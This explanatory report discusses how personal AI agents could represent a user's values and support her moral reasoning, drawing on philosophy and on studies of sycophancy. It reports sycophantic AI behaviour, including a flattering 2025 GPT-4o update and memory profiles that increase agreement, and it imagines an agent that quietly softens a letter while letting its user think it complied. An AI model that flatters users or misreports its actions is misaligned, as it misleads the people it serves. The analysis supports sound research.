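# Personal AI agents that represent a user's values and support moral reasoning without manipulation

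## What a personal AI agent is meant to do with its user's values

A personal AI agent is an AI system that keeps a model of one user and advises or acts for them. It might answer their email, negotiate a bill or talk through the user's quarrel with a friend. The user is the agent's principal, the usual term in law and economics for a person on whose behalf someone else acts. The agent needs some idea of what its user cares about, because without one it is hard to choose well for them or help them think.

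A personal AI agent is meant to represent its user's values when it deals with others on the user's behalf. It should not manipulate those values. Manipulating them means influencing them in a way that wrongs the user, though philosophers disagree about what makes an influence wrongful. The agent should also support the user's own moral reasoning by helping the user see the question more clearly while leaving the decision to the user.

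People already take personal questions to general-purpose chatbots. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, about half use chatbots, and one in ten use them for emotional support (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). The share who use them for emotional support ranges from 20% of adults under 30 to 2% of those 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

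Personal guidance is closer to moral advice than emotional support is. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found that roughly 6% sought guidance on what the user should do in their own life. It sorted these into nine topics, including ethics, but health, careers, relationships and money made up 76% of the total. The ethics category probably undercounts moral questions, since Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic. A daughter's question about whether to put her father in a care home would most likely count as health or relationships.

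### One family, three jobs

The daughter's father is 84, has fallen twice and cannot go on living alone. Years ago she and her brother promised him he would never go into a care home. Her brother wants to keep the promise by hiring carers, which in practice means she covers the nights. She hands the whole matter to her agent.

Part of the agent's work is bargaining. It writes to four care homes, asks about fees and night staffing, and pushes for a trial month. To do this well, it has to know her priorities (near his friends, a garden, a limit on cost) and act in her interest. It should not reveal the most she would pay, or settle for a cheap place an hour away because price is the easiest thing to compare.

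With her brother, she needs an agent that helps her see what divides them, not one that bargains hard. They disagree partly about facts, such as what home care costs and how dangerous the stairs are. They also disagree about moral questions, such as whether a promise to a healthy man still binds now that he is frail, and whether one sibling may keep a promise at the other's expense. A good agent separates the factual questions from the moral ones and states the brother's case in a form that he would recognise.

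The agent must not settle the matter through its choice of words. If it describes the options as "keeping your promise to Dad" and "putting him in an institution", it steers the user toward caring for her father at home. Describing them as "an exhausted daughter on the night shift" and "professional care" steers her toward the institution, and every word in both versions may be true. The agent could also leave out a third option, such as her father moving in with her brother. She would still feel that the decision was entirely hers.

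An agent can do one of these jobs well and fail at the others. It might negotiate a very good contract with a home that the daughter chose only because the agent buried the alternatives. A strictly neutral agent might give her a table of prices, which would not help her with the promise. It is the father's life, but he is not the agent's principal, so even perfect loyalty to the daughter would leave a moral question open.

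Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, draw similar lines by asking what can go wrong. A conversation with an AI system can leave people with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not authentically theirs, or with actions that do not fit their values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest:

- The AI system leads her to think that the forest is degraded scrubland, so she has the facts wrong.
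- She has the facts right, but pressure that she does not notice brings her round to the view that economic needs should override the forest.
- She has the facts right and values the forest, but she is short of time and asks the AI system to draft her public comment. The comment does not express her position.

The badly drafted comment could be an error that involves no manipulation. An agent could avoid all three harms and still fail to help her think, so the goal needs to include support for moral reasoning separately.

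People also seem less willing to let an AI act for them than advise them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people choose among three AI advisors for hypothetical tasks. Participants rejected all three in 12% of choices when the advisor would only advise them, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf. The researchers had built every advisor from the participant's own answers to a values questionnaire, so the refusals are hard to attribute to a difference in values.

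### Where the idea came from

The philosophy is much older than the software. In 1952 Roderick Firth, explaining what moral language means, proposed that a moral statement is a statement about how an ideal observer, an imaginary judge who is fully informed and impartial, would react. In 2015 Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed software that gives moral advice by the user's own criteria. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) combined the two ideas in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, which proposed an advisor modelled on Firth's observer, except that each user supplies the moral principles. In 2024 the proposals began to address language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, suggested an advisor that learns a user's changing values from the user's own writing. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024),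 in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, considered future assistants that plan and act. Over 2025 and 2026 the discussion expanded to include agents that act for their users, and Park and colleagues, among other researchers, began to run experiments on what people would let these agents do.

### How a language model becomes a personal agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It contains a very large set of numbers, which developers keep adjusting as they run the program on an enormous amount of writing, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. To predict text about contracts or family quarrels well, the program has to learn a lot about those subjects.

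At this point the model can continue any text but is a poor assistant. A second stage, post-training, fixes that. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. Developers first train the model on a broad set of ideal responses. They then have it write its own responses to prompts, and they score those responses. Finally, they adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely, so the source of the scores matters a great deal.

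A model on its own only writes text, but it becomes an agent when other software turns that text into actions and feeds back the results. Suppose the daughter asks for a viewing at a care home. The model writes a search request, and the software runs the search and adds the results to the text the model reads next. The model then writes an email, the software sends it, and the cycle continues until the viewing is in her diary. Gabriel and colleagues define an advanced assistant as a system that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user in line with the user's expectations. Nobody can spell out every expectation in advance, so the agent has to work out the rest from the user's values.

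A personal AI agent uses memory to fill in what it needs to know about its user. A language model normally carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so the product built around it stores past conversations, or a short profile distilled from them, and places this text before the user's new message. The profile might read "father is 84; cares about fairness between siblings". This text changes the model's answer without changing the numbers inside the model. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) note in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* that Google's Gemini can also draw on a user's web searches, and Meta's AI app on Facebook and Instagram activity. Giubilini and colleagues favour a deeper kind of personalisation, which does change the numbers, by training the model further on one person's writing.

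Gabriel and colleagues stress that personalisation makes an assistant more useful but also leaves its user more exposed to inappropriate influence. An agent with a record of the daughter's guilt about the promise can use it to handle the subject with care or to pressure her.

### Approval and sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Agreeing with a user who is right doesn't count. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) reserve the word for agreement when the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance.

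The standard explanation is that models learn to flatter because they are trained on people's approval. No one can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers ask people which of two answers they prefer. They then commonly train a second model to predict these choices and use its predictions as scores in post-training. If people slightly prefer answers that take their side, each round of training nudges the model towards taking the user's side, even though nobody asked for flattery.

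People tend to prefer sycophantic answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, one on invented conflicts and one on conflicts from the participants' own lives (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025). In both, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Sharma and colleagues also found that Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than the baseline to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions.

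In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores used in training. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI attributes this to a combination of changes that weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update before release had seemed to like it.

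Still, human approval does not consistently reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta graded three large collections of human preference judgements. The preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. The gap was often widest where agreement was appropriate. Personalisation had a clearer effect on model behaviour. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

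Jain and colleagues had reached a similar result with two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Memory profiles increased overly agreeable advice by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, so the effect does not seem inevitable. Anthropic reports that after training to reduce sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. The company cannot tell how much of the drop that training caused.

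This is a problem for a personal agent, because it needs a profile of the user to represent her. The daughter's agent hears only her side of a family dispute, and its own notes describe her as devoted and overstretched. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of guidance conversations overall and in 25% of those about relationships, where Claude often agreed that the other party was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. The daughter would probably see an agent that did this as loyal.

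### Values, preferences and moral principles

A preference ranks one option above another in a particular situation, as when the daughter prefers the home near the park to the one by the station. Values are broader. Sharma and colleagues, following the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, define them as guiding principles that carry across situations and shape how a person judges them. Family closeness, independence and security are examples. A moral principle is a general claim about what people ought to do, such as "keep your promises". Values need not be moral (adventure is one example), and a moral principle, unlike a personal value, is meant to apply to the brother as much as the daughter.

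An agent cannot simply infer a user's values from their choices, because the same value can support opposite choices. In an example from Park and colleagues, a parent who puts family first could turn down a promotion to be at home with the children, or take it because the money will support them. When their participants chose an advisor to ask about a dilemma, 40% of selections went to the most popular one, which argued from the participant's stronger value but recommended the option that value would not ordinarily favour. So people do not just want to hear the answer they expect, at least when they are only asking for advice.

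People's choices also don't always reflect their values. Giubilini and Savulescu describe a person who cares about the environment and wants to recycle an empty cup, but may not know what the cup is made of or where each bin's contents go, and so often picks the wrong bin. An agent that looked only at which bin the person used would conclude that they care little about recycling.

Here the person has sound values but lacks information. Whether someone's values can themselves be mistaken depends on a much older dispute. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. On this view, if breaking the promise to the father is wrong, it is wrong even if the whole family has convinced itself otherwise. Anti-realists deny that such truths exist. Some of them, the emotivists, hold that "breaking the promise is wrong" expresses an emotion and states no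 fact. Others allow that moral claims can be true, but only relative to the attitudes of some person or group.

What it means to help depends on whether moral realism is right. If it is, a conversation that moves the daughter from a false moral belief to a true one has improved her judgement, though the agent may still have wronged her if it tricked her into the change. If anti-realism is right, there is no independent moral truth for her to approach, so "improved" has to mean something like better informed, more consistent or more fully her own. Giubilini and Savulescu avoid much of this problem by having the agent advise the user on what she ought to do if she holds certain principles. That works well enough for a user who can state her principles and still holds them when the agent acts.

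## Which of a person's values the agent should follow

Few people could write down their moral principles on request, and those who could might give different ones a month later. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) argue in *Artificial Moral Advisors* that people largely rebuild their moral values to suit the situation and the options in front of them. People's judgements shift with details such as whether a harm involves physical contact. On this view, a user never has a bias-free moment in which she could enter her "true" values once and for all.

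An agent can still ask the user what she values. It can also look at what she does, which of her desires she would rather not have, and the person she hopes to become. These may conflict. The daughter with the frail father says that fairness between her and her brother comes first, but her calendar shows that she drives to her father's house every time her brother cancels. She wishes she didn't feel so guilty whenever she thinks about a care home. She also hopes to become someone who can sit with her father on his bad days without looking at the clock, though she can't yet say what is good about those afternoons.

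An agent that followed her stated value would press her brother to take half the nights. If it went by her calendar, it would rearrange her week around more nights of her own. If it acted on her wish to be rid of the guilt, it would help her consider the care homes fairly. If it acted on her hope, it would favour whatever arrangement gives her unhurried time with her father, wherever he lives.

### What people do, want to want, and hope to value

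Behaviour is a useful check on what people say they value. Giubilini and colleagues want the agent to point out when, for example, a user speaks up for climate action but lives in a carbon-intensive way. They also imagine Alex, who cares about family and loyalty but has taken a job with long hours and a lot of travel. From her calendar and email, the agent could tell her that her career has taken priority over her family in the past year. But a calendar can't show whether Alex now cares less about her parents or her boss keeps making her travel.

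Choices may create values as well as reveal them. Giubilini and colleagues think that an environmentalist whose family lives a long flight away may not know whether her commitment to the environment or to her family matters more to her until she decides whether to go. If they are right, there may not yet be an answer for an agent to find in her past.

People's desires about their own desires are a different kind of evidence. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called these second-order desires in a 1971 paper. His unwilling addict wants the drug, but he also wants that craving not to be what moves him to act. When he takes the drug, he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own made him do it. An agent that ordered the drug because he keeps taking it would be acting on a desire he doesn't want to act on.

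This is a good reason not to treat every desire as an instruction, but second-order desires can be misguided too. One question in Pomona College's course notes on Frankfurt's paper is whether someone might be freer acting on a desire than on the wish to be rid of it. A man who loves other men but was raised to believe this is sinful may wish that he didn't. It would be cruel for an agent to treat that wish as settling what he values. Another question in the notes is why anyone should stop at the second order, since people can have desires about those desires as well.

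Agnes Callard's 2018 book *Aspiration* discusses people who, unlike Frankfurt's addict, don't yet know what they would prefer. In her example, a student named Gina signs up for a music appreciation class. Gina doesn't much value classical music, but she has caught glimpses of something in it and wants to value it more. She has a reason she can state now (the class looks worthwhile) and a fuller reason she will understand only if the class works. Callard calls reasons like this proleptic. An agent that followed Gina's current tastes would recommend another psychology course instead of the music class.

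*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book, argues that her aspirants are not believable because they respect their pursuits intellectually but have no real desire to engage in them. This matters for a personal agent because a user who only respects classical music may be trying to please a parent, yet she would look a lot like Gina from the outside.

### Choices that change the chooser

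Some experiences change what a person values in ways she can't assess beforehand. L. A. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, calls an experience transformative if it teaches the person something she could learn only by having it and also changes what she cares about or how she defines herself.

Paul imagines an offer to become a vampire. Your vampire friends all recommend it, but the bite may have changed what they want. Her real-life example is having a child. People often decide whether to have one by imagining life as a parent and comparing it with the life they have. According to Paul, someone who has never had a child can't do this, because she can't know what that life would be like. She will also judge the result by values she doesn't have yet.

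Giubilini and colleagues suggest that an agent might forecast how a user's priorities would shift after a major life event, though they call the idea highly speculative. Suppose an agent correctly forecasts that a user who loves her work and her quiet evenings would be glad to have had a child. She could reasonably object that she would be glad only because becoming a parent had changed her values. The forecast is still useful, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should follow her present values or her future ones.

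*Expecting the Unexpected*, a reply to Paul, is more optimistic about what people can know. It argues that new experiences resemble old ones, which often gives a person enough partial knowledge to estimate how desirable a new one would be. Someone who has looked after a baby nephew for a month, for example, knows something about parenthood. This seems right for many decisions, but it addresses only her ignorance of the experience and not the change in her values.

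The change may also come slowly. Carel and Kidd (2019) argue in *Expanding transformative experience* that many transformative experiences build up gradually, and caring for a frail parent could easily be one of them. No single event would then prompt the agent to ask the daughter again what matters to her. Liu and colleagues point out that by the time people notice their values have shifted, they may already have acted on outdated advice.

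### Lang's two models

Benjamin Lang's *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon* (2025) proposes an agent designed around this kind of change. The agent keeps one model of its user as she is now, which Lang calls the digital duplicate, and another of her aspirational self, the person she wants to become. When she asks for advice, the agent compares the two and gives the answer it predicts will do most to narrow the gap. Both models start from what the agent has learned about her, and both can change.

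Suppose a user is staying with a generous host and asks her agent whether to eat the meat dish he has made. If she aspires to be a strict vegetarian, the agent will probably help her decline politely. If she only wants to be more thoughtful about what she eats, accepting it might fit that aim well enough.

The second model also needs to cover how she wants to reach her goals. For example, someone who hopes to lose 20 pounds by Christmas through diet and changes to her routine has not asked for a plan to lose the weight in a month by any means necessary.

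The design uses what the user says and does to model her present self, and what she hopes to be to model her aspirational self. Where the two conflict, the agent works towards the aspirational self. This is sensible if the agent has modelled that self correctly, but Lang concedes that a person's idea of who she wants to be may be vague, contradictory or romanticised. It also rarely stays the same for long.

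In what Lang calls the Anchoring Problem, the agent has to choose between holding the user to the values she started with ("dropping anchor") and adjusting to whatever she now says she values ("chasing the horizon").

### The lapsed vegetarian

Lang's main case is a lapsed vegetarian whose agent believes she wants to become vegetarian again. When she asks about the host's dish, the agent reminds her of this. She answers that it has her wrong, and that the person it describes is neither who she is nor who she wants to be. She is telling the agent that its picture of her is false, not asking it to go easier on her.

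Assuming that they haven't simply misunderstood each other, Lang sees three possible explanations:

- **The models are poor.** Perhaps she gave up meat for a year to suit a partner, and the agent took this for conviction. If she can show that it got her wrong, it should concede the point and correct its models.
- **Her values have really changed.** The models were accurate once, but she has since thought again about eating meat. The agent should revise them and stop appealing to a value that she has given up.
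- **She still holds the value and is disowning it.** She may lack self-knowledge, or she may be giving way to what philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will: acting against her own better judgement. The agent shouldn't rewrite its models on her word alone. It should say why it doubts her account and ask her about it. If she agrees that she still cares, it can help her live up to the value, for instance by making the practical side easier.

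She decides what to eat in every case. The agent can refuse to update its picture of her, but Lang does not let it overrule her choice.

Lang thinks it is fairly easy to tell a poor model of a user's values from a real change in them if the user is honest and knows herself reasonably well. If she says she "never" held the value, the model was probably wrong, whereas if she says she "no longer" holds it, she has probably changed. This relies on her memory, though, and Giubilini and colleagues cite psychological evidence that people remember their past choices in self-serving ways. The agent's records might be more reliable, but they are also what she is disputing.

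Weakness of will is hard to tell from a change of mind, because the two can sound identical. A woman who says that vegetarianism is too much to ask of people may have reconsidered her view, or she may be tired of resisting lamb. Her claim can also be a serious argument, since some philosophers consider excessive demands a reason against a moral theory.

Giubilini and Savulescu imagined such a case for their advisor. Its user is a utilitarian, who believes that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. The advice he gets is so demanding that he gives up strict utilitarianism for a milder view. Lang agrees that this could be a real revision of the user's values. It could also be an excuse, if the user has gone from "I find this too hard to live by" to "this is too much to ask of anyone" while his better judgement hasn't changed.

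Lang draws on Callard to explain why thinking harder might not help a person with weakness of will. On Callard's account, such a person has two outlooks that exclude each other. When a vegetarian is tempted to eat lamb, the taste isn't even a small reason to eat it in her dominant outlook, the one she endorses when she deliberates, but it is a good reason in her subordinate outlook. She can't weigh the taste against the animal's life, because neither outlook lets her count both. Leaving the taste out of her deliberations doesn't stop her from being tempted by it.

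Many conflicts between a person's wishes are simpler. For example, a visitor with one day in a town might want to hike and to hear the orchestra but have time for only one. Neither wish undermines the other, so the agent can help her weigh them without suspecting her of weakness of will.

For the harder conflicts, Lang suggests that a user's feeling of dissonance or self-betrayal points to weakness of will, while a sense that the old value is now foreign to her points to a real change in her values. The agent should ask for more explanation when a change is sudden, large and poorly motivated than when it is small and easy to understand. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the agent should leave its models unchanged for now and keep listening. Lang calls this exchange of reasons co-reasoning.

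The signs are plausible, but Lang offers them as philosophy and doesn't test them on anyone. Most of the evidence also has to come from the user, so it will be unreliable if she is good at fooling herself. Guilt in particular seems a poor guide, because people who leave a strict religion can feel guilty for years about things they no longer think are wrong.

### Holding on and giving way

A developer might prefer a simple rule, such as holding the user to her original values whatever she says later. This protects her in weak moments, but it treats every later change as a weak moment. A woman who has thought carefully and gone back to eating meat would keep getting reminders about animals. Lang points out that people can revise their wills, divorce and withdraw consent, and that this makes sense because people really do change.

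Michael Schrage makes a similar complaint in *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent*, a 2026 working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management. He argues that an agent that perfectly obeys the preferences its user stated at one point in time can still stop her from changing as a person.

The other simple rule is to believe whatever the user said last. This sounds more respectful, and users would probably like it, because people tend to rate agreeable AI systems highly. An agent following this rule would go along with the vegetarian when she wanted lamb, and again each time she wanted meat afterward.

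Schrage gives the example of a chief financial officer who clears a queue of seventeen recommendations from an agent after midnight, before an earnings call. The same officer had set the quarter's priorities when thinking more clearly. An agent that always obeys the latest instruction will follow the late-night decisions over those priorities if the two conflict.

Schrage proposes that the officer write the agent a charter that newer instructions don't automatically override. Suppose the charter requires the agent to flag any supplier renewal over 5%, and at 11pm the officer orders it to push one through anyway. The agent records the conflict and shows it to the officer, without complying or refusing. Schrage thinks the charter deserves this authority because the officer wrote it after reflection and at some distance from temptation.

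This is a good way to handle supplier contracts, though Schrage reports no experiments. It is less convincing for moral values. People can hold a prejudice calmly, and a rule they wrote when calm may be a worse guide than a doubt they have later. A flag also doesn't extend the deadline. If the renewal lapses at midnight while the agent is waiting for an answer, the agent has in effect refused it.

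Another drawback of following every new statement is that the agent may have helped produce it. Giubilini and colleagues mention the worry that an agent's description of its user could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. If Alex's agent tells her that she now puts career before family, she might accept this and start to live by it. The agent would then record career as her main value and treat its description as confirmed. If the agent had also kept its earlier record of her values, it could at least show her what had changed since it began advising her.

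Lang concludes that the agent should by default support the outlook the user endorses when she deliberates, but let her challenge that outlook. This seems about right for the lapsed vegetarian.

### When the impulse is better than the principle

The default handles the case of Huckleberry Finn badly. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck, a boy escaping an abusive home, travels down the river on a raft with Jim, who is escaping slavery. Huck becomes convinced that he ought to turn Jim in. He paddles off to do it, but when he meets two slave hunters, he finds that he can't. He tells them that the man on the raft is white and keeps them away by pretending that his father has smallpox.

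Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder call this inverse akrasia. As in any case of weak will, Huck acts against his own judgement about what is right, but what he does is better than what he thought he should do.

If Huck had a personal agent, it would model his aspirational self as a boy who hands Jim over, because Huck believes he should. Huck feels guilty about protecting Jim, which Lang counts as a sign of weakness of will. His change of course is also sudden, it matters enormously, and he can't justify it. From all of these signs, the agent should conclude that Huck is being weak-willed and help him become a boy who turns Jim in.

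Lang acknowledges that the signs are fallible and that an impulse the user doesn't yet endorse may be the start of a new aspiration. But the signs don't distinguish Huck from the vegetarian with her lamb. Readers can tell the two apart because they know slavery is wrong, but an agent that reasons only from its user's values can't use that knowledge.

More generally, Arpaly writes in her book *Unprincipled Virtue* that "sometimes an agent is more rational for acting against her better judgment" (quoted in the blog post *Rational Akrasia*, 2009). A person's considered judgement can be badly confused, and then following it makes things worse.

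An agent that tried to serve Huck's real self, whether or not he endorsed it, would have to decide which of his impulses counted, and it could easily pick the ones its developers admire. Some philosophers hold that conduct reveals a person's true values, and they often cite Huck's protection of Jim as showing who he really is. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* argues against them and concludes that philosophers who judge people by the quality of their motives should stop talking about real selves altogether. An agent would be in no better position than these philosophers to find one.

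Richard Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, doubts that Huck sees the impulse he acts on as simply wrong. Twain later described the episode as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience". Holton takes this to mean that Huck can already recognise his feeling for Jim as a moral one. If so, an agent that asked Huck about Jim as well as about his principles might discover that he was torn.

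He might not be able to explain it, though. Twain recalled that when he was ten, he saw a man kill a slave with a lump of iron ore. It seemed to him "somehow wrong", but he could not have said why. Lang asks users to justify only the claim that their values have changed, not the new values. Even that requirement favours people who are good at explaining themselves, so an agent should hesitate to count a user's failure to explain herself against her.

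### Why the method can't be neutral

Lang's agent relies on a theory of how values change, including what counts as weakness of will, and people disagree about this. Socrates held that weakness of will is impossible, and that people who seem to act against their better judgement are ignorant of what is best. A user who agreed with Socrates might want an agent that never classified her actions as weak-willed.

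Lang argues that letting each user choose the theory leads to a paradox, because the agent must be ready to revise anything it personalises. Suppose the user starts with Callard's theory and later rejects it. The agent uses Callard's theory to decide whether this is a real change of mind. If it accepts the change, it discards the theory that gave it the authority to do so. Lang concludes that the method for accepting changes has to stay outside the user's control.

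The paradox may be weaker than he thinks. A country can use its constitutional amendment procedure to change that procedure, and the new rules are valid because the old ones allowed them. In the same way, an agent could replace its theory with one that the old theory allows. But its developers would still have to supply the first theory, because the agent would need one before it could accept anything from the user.

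So a personalised advisor is less neutral than it first appears. It needn't tell anyone to be a vegetarian or a utilitarian, but it relies on an account of when people mean what they say. Lang admits this and calls his design's neutrality qualified. He also bars users from using personalisation to put themselves under an AI dictator that ignores their own perspective, even if they sincerely believe that the AI knows better. Schrage goes further and argues that no default is neutral, because every default decides something for the user.

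This is a reason for developers to tell users which theory of weakness of will the agent applies, so that the vegetarian can see why it doubts her. Personalised advice can still be worth giving, and an agent with no view about weakness of will would have to believe everything or nothing that its user said about having changed.

### Users whose values would harm others

This report has so far assumed that the user's values are worth serving. Lang's test case is a sincere eugenicist who believes that humanity's highest good is to eliminate disability, by forced sterilisation if necessary. An agent that helps people live up to their values would help him pursue that goal.

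Lang first replies that developers could accept the risk, since many useful technologies also have harmful uses. If they find the risk unacceptable, they could exclude values well outside what people currently regard as open to moral debate. Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor has similar limits. According to Liu and colleagues, moral experts set a baseline for it that rules out advice to kill or steal, whatever the user's own principles.

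Both limits are more complicated than they look. Liu and colleagues point out that a ban on racial discrimination could block a user who wants to favour minority-owned businesses, and that a ban on all violence would forbid tackling an armed attacker. Giubilini and Savulescu expect such cases to be rare. Liu and colleagues reply that moral values conflict every day, and that whoever writes the baseline has to prefer some moral principles to others without settled agreement about which.

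Expert panels and public opinion also go wrong in different ways. Limits based on public opinion can be no better than the public's moral views. Twain grew up in a town in Missouri, a slave state, where he never heard anyone call slavery wrong and local preachers taught that God approved of it. An agent with limits based on that town's opinion might well have refused to help Huck hide Jim. A panel of experts could do better than the town, but users would have to trust whoever picked the experts. The companies behind today's commercial chatbots largely set the limits themselves, and Lang notes that ChatGPT already refuses to explain how to get away with murder.

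Lang also considers young people who want to be online influencers and whose values may be vain or materialistic. He thinks that ruling out these values would be like ruling that one school of moral philosophy is better than another, which a personalised advisor is meant to avoid. A better limit would exclude values that lead to harming people without their consent, as the eugenicist's do, but allow those of the would-be influencer, who mostly risks her own time.

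Lang is more persuaded by the reply that a good agent would question the eugenicist's convictions rather than simply strengthen them. If bad values tend not to survive self-examination, he would end up better than if he had been left alone. This is possible, but some people examine themselves a great deal without improving. Heinrich Himmler, who directed the Nazi genocide, told his audience at Posen in 1943 that decency was owed to "those of our own blood and to no one else". According to the biography that Holton cites, he blamed his stomach pains on his constant efforts to be "good and decent". An agent that helped him become more like his aspirational self would have made him worse.

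Callard would deny that this was aspiration, because she holds that a person can aspire only to something good. That requirement would exclude Himmler from Lang's design, but only if the agent could tell good values from bad ones. It would then no longer be reasoning from the user's values alone. An agent that serves the public safely needs some fixed limits, and its developers should defend them as moral judgements.

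An agent can refuse some requests and still represent its user, just as a lawyer who won't forge a document for a client is still that client's lawyer. Suppose the daughter, desperate about money, tells her agent to frighten her father into signing over his house. The agent can refuse, tell her so, and still represent her. But if it sends him a gentle letter and lets her believe it did as she asked, it no longer represents her, because she doesn't know what it is saying in her name.

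The same applies to the agent's record of her values. The agent may decline to act on her wish for the house, but it shouldn't record that she cares most about her father's independence just because that would be a nicer thing to want. A false record would distort its later advice, even on matters where nobody could be harmed.

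## How an AI models a person's values, and how accurately

An agent can record its user's values honestly and still get them wrong. The daughter's agent might rank her father's independence first because she once said, on a good day, that it mattered most. It might leave out money because the subject embarrasses her and she never raises it. The mistakes an agent makes depend a lot on where it gets its information.

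### What each source captures

The most direct way to learn a person's values is to ask them. Schwartz's revised Portrait Values Questionnaire has 57 short descriptions of people, three for each of 19 values. One describes someone who thinks it is important to care for nature. Respondents rate how much each person resembles them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

Some people rate almost everything highly, so the scoring adjusts for this. The score for each value is the average of its three ratings minus the respondent's average across all 57 items. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the daughter averages 5 on the tradition items and 4.5 overall, while her brother averages 4 on tradition and 3 overall. Her tradition score is 0.5 and his is 1. His score is higher, even though he gave lower ratings, because tradition matters more to him relative to his other values.

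The adjustment can't correct for a question that someone misunderstood or answered wishfully. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) gave the questionnaire to 20 people and later asked them about their answers. One had misread some of the questions. Another said her cautious answers came from a Korean habit of choosing the middle of the scale. A third thought that people answer surveys in ways that make them feel better about themselves.

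An interviewer can ask follow-up questions, which might have helped a participant who felt that the answers to many items depended on the situation. Yun and colleagues note that a chatbot interviewer may reduce people's urge to give the respectable answer, but that pushy questions can feel like an invasion of privacy. Questions can also suggest answers. If the agent asks the daughter how guilty she would feel about a care home, it implies that guilt is what matters.

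A person's own writing can show what she cared about over many years, in words that no researcher chose for her. But people usually write for a reader. The daughter's emails to her brother contain arguments she made to win, and her posts about her father may be kinder than her private thoughts. A model of someone who writes very little would lack detail, however strong her values are.

Records of behaviour don't depend on what the user is willing to say. Giubilini and colleagues suggest connecting an agent to email, financial data, social media and fitness trackers. They also mention an objection from writing on self-tracking that people come to manage what they can measure in their lives and neglect the rest. Location data can show how many hours the daughter spent at her father's house, but not whether she was patient with him.

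A chatbot can already draw on a user's past conversations. These are full of detail, and people talk more freely when nobody is asking about their values. But people mostly talk about whatever is on their minds at the time. One participant in Yun and colleagues' study pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, the chatbot would base its whole impression of her on that.

The worst mistakes come from what people never mention. Another participant had rated the security of his country 5 out of 6. The AI, answering for him, rated it 2 on the grounds that he didn't really think about it. Its only evidence was that the subject had never come up. People rarely talk about things they take for granted, and some of those things matter to them enormously.

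### A model trained on one person's writing

iSAGE, a system proposed by Giubilini and colleagues, would combine most of these sources. The user selects texts that bear on her moral views, such as private reflections, social media posts, questionnaire answers and transcripts of conversations about moral dilemmas. Developers then train a language model further on these texts to better predict what she would write.

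When the user asks for advice, the system describes the kind of person who would have made her past choices, including which values that person puts first and which option they would probably take now. It also reports its confidence level, the factors it relied on and how much weight it gave each one. She can reject the description, and Giubilini and colleagues think that working out why she disagrees would teach her something.

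Training a model to predict a person's words rewards it for matching her style as well as her values. The model could quickly learn that she writes short sentences and apologises a lot, but learn much less about what she would give up for her brother. The model's explanations of its advice are also generated text, and they may not describe what actually produced the advice.

Giubilini and colleagues say that their contribution is theoretical and that nobody had tested such a system for moral guidance when they wrote. Some of the closest evidence they cite comes from a 2024 study by Dong, Hu and Collier, who asked language models to predict a user's preferences from a description of that user. The models were right more than 80% of the time when they reported high confidence, but this figure excludes the cases where they were unsure. An agent that could identify those cases could ask the user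 about them, so the confidence report might be more useful than the prediction.

Giubilini and colleagues also worry about how users would react to the results. Someone who thinks of herself as an environmentalist might learn from the system that she hasn't lived up to that ideal, and give up on the cause. She might also start to doubt her ability to describe herself at all.

### Rules that the user selects

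An agent can avoid much of this guesswork if the user tells it which rules to follow. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) describes a working prototype. The user chooses from a library of rule sets, such as those for vegans, Jewish dietary law and material suitable for schools. She then sets how strictly the agent should follow each one, from 1 (a gentle suggestion) to 5 (an absolute mandate).

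A second AI system, which Watson and colleagues call the superego, checks the agent's plans against these rules before the agent carries them out. It can allow an action, block it, suggest a different one or ask the user what she wants. A fixed set of safety rules applies whatever she has chosen. Users can also copy and edit a published rule set.

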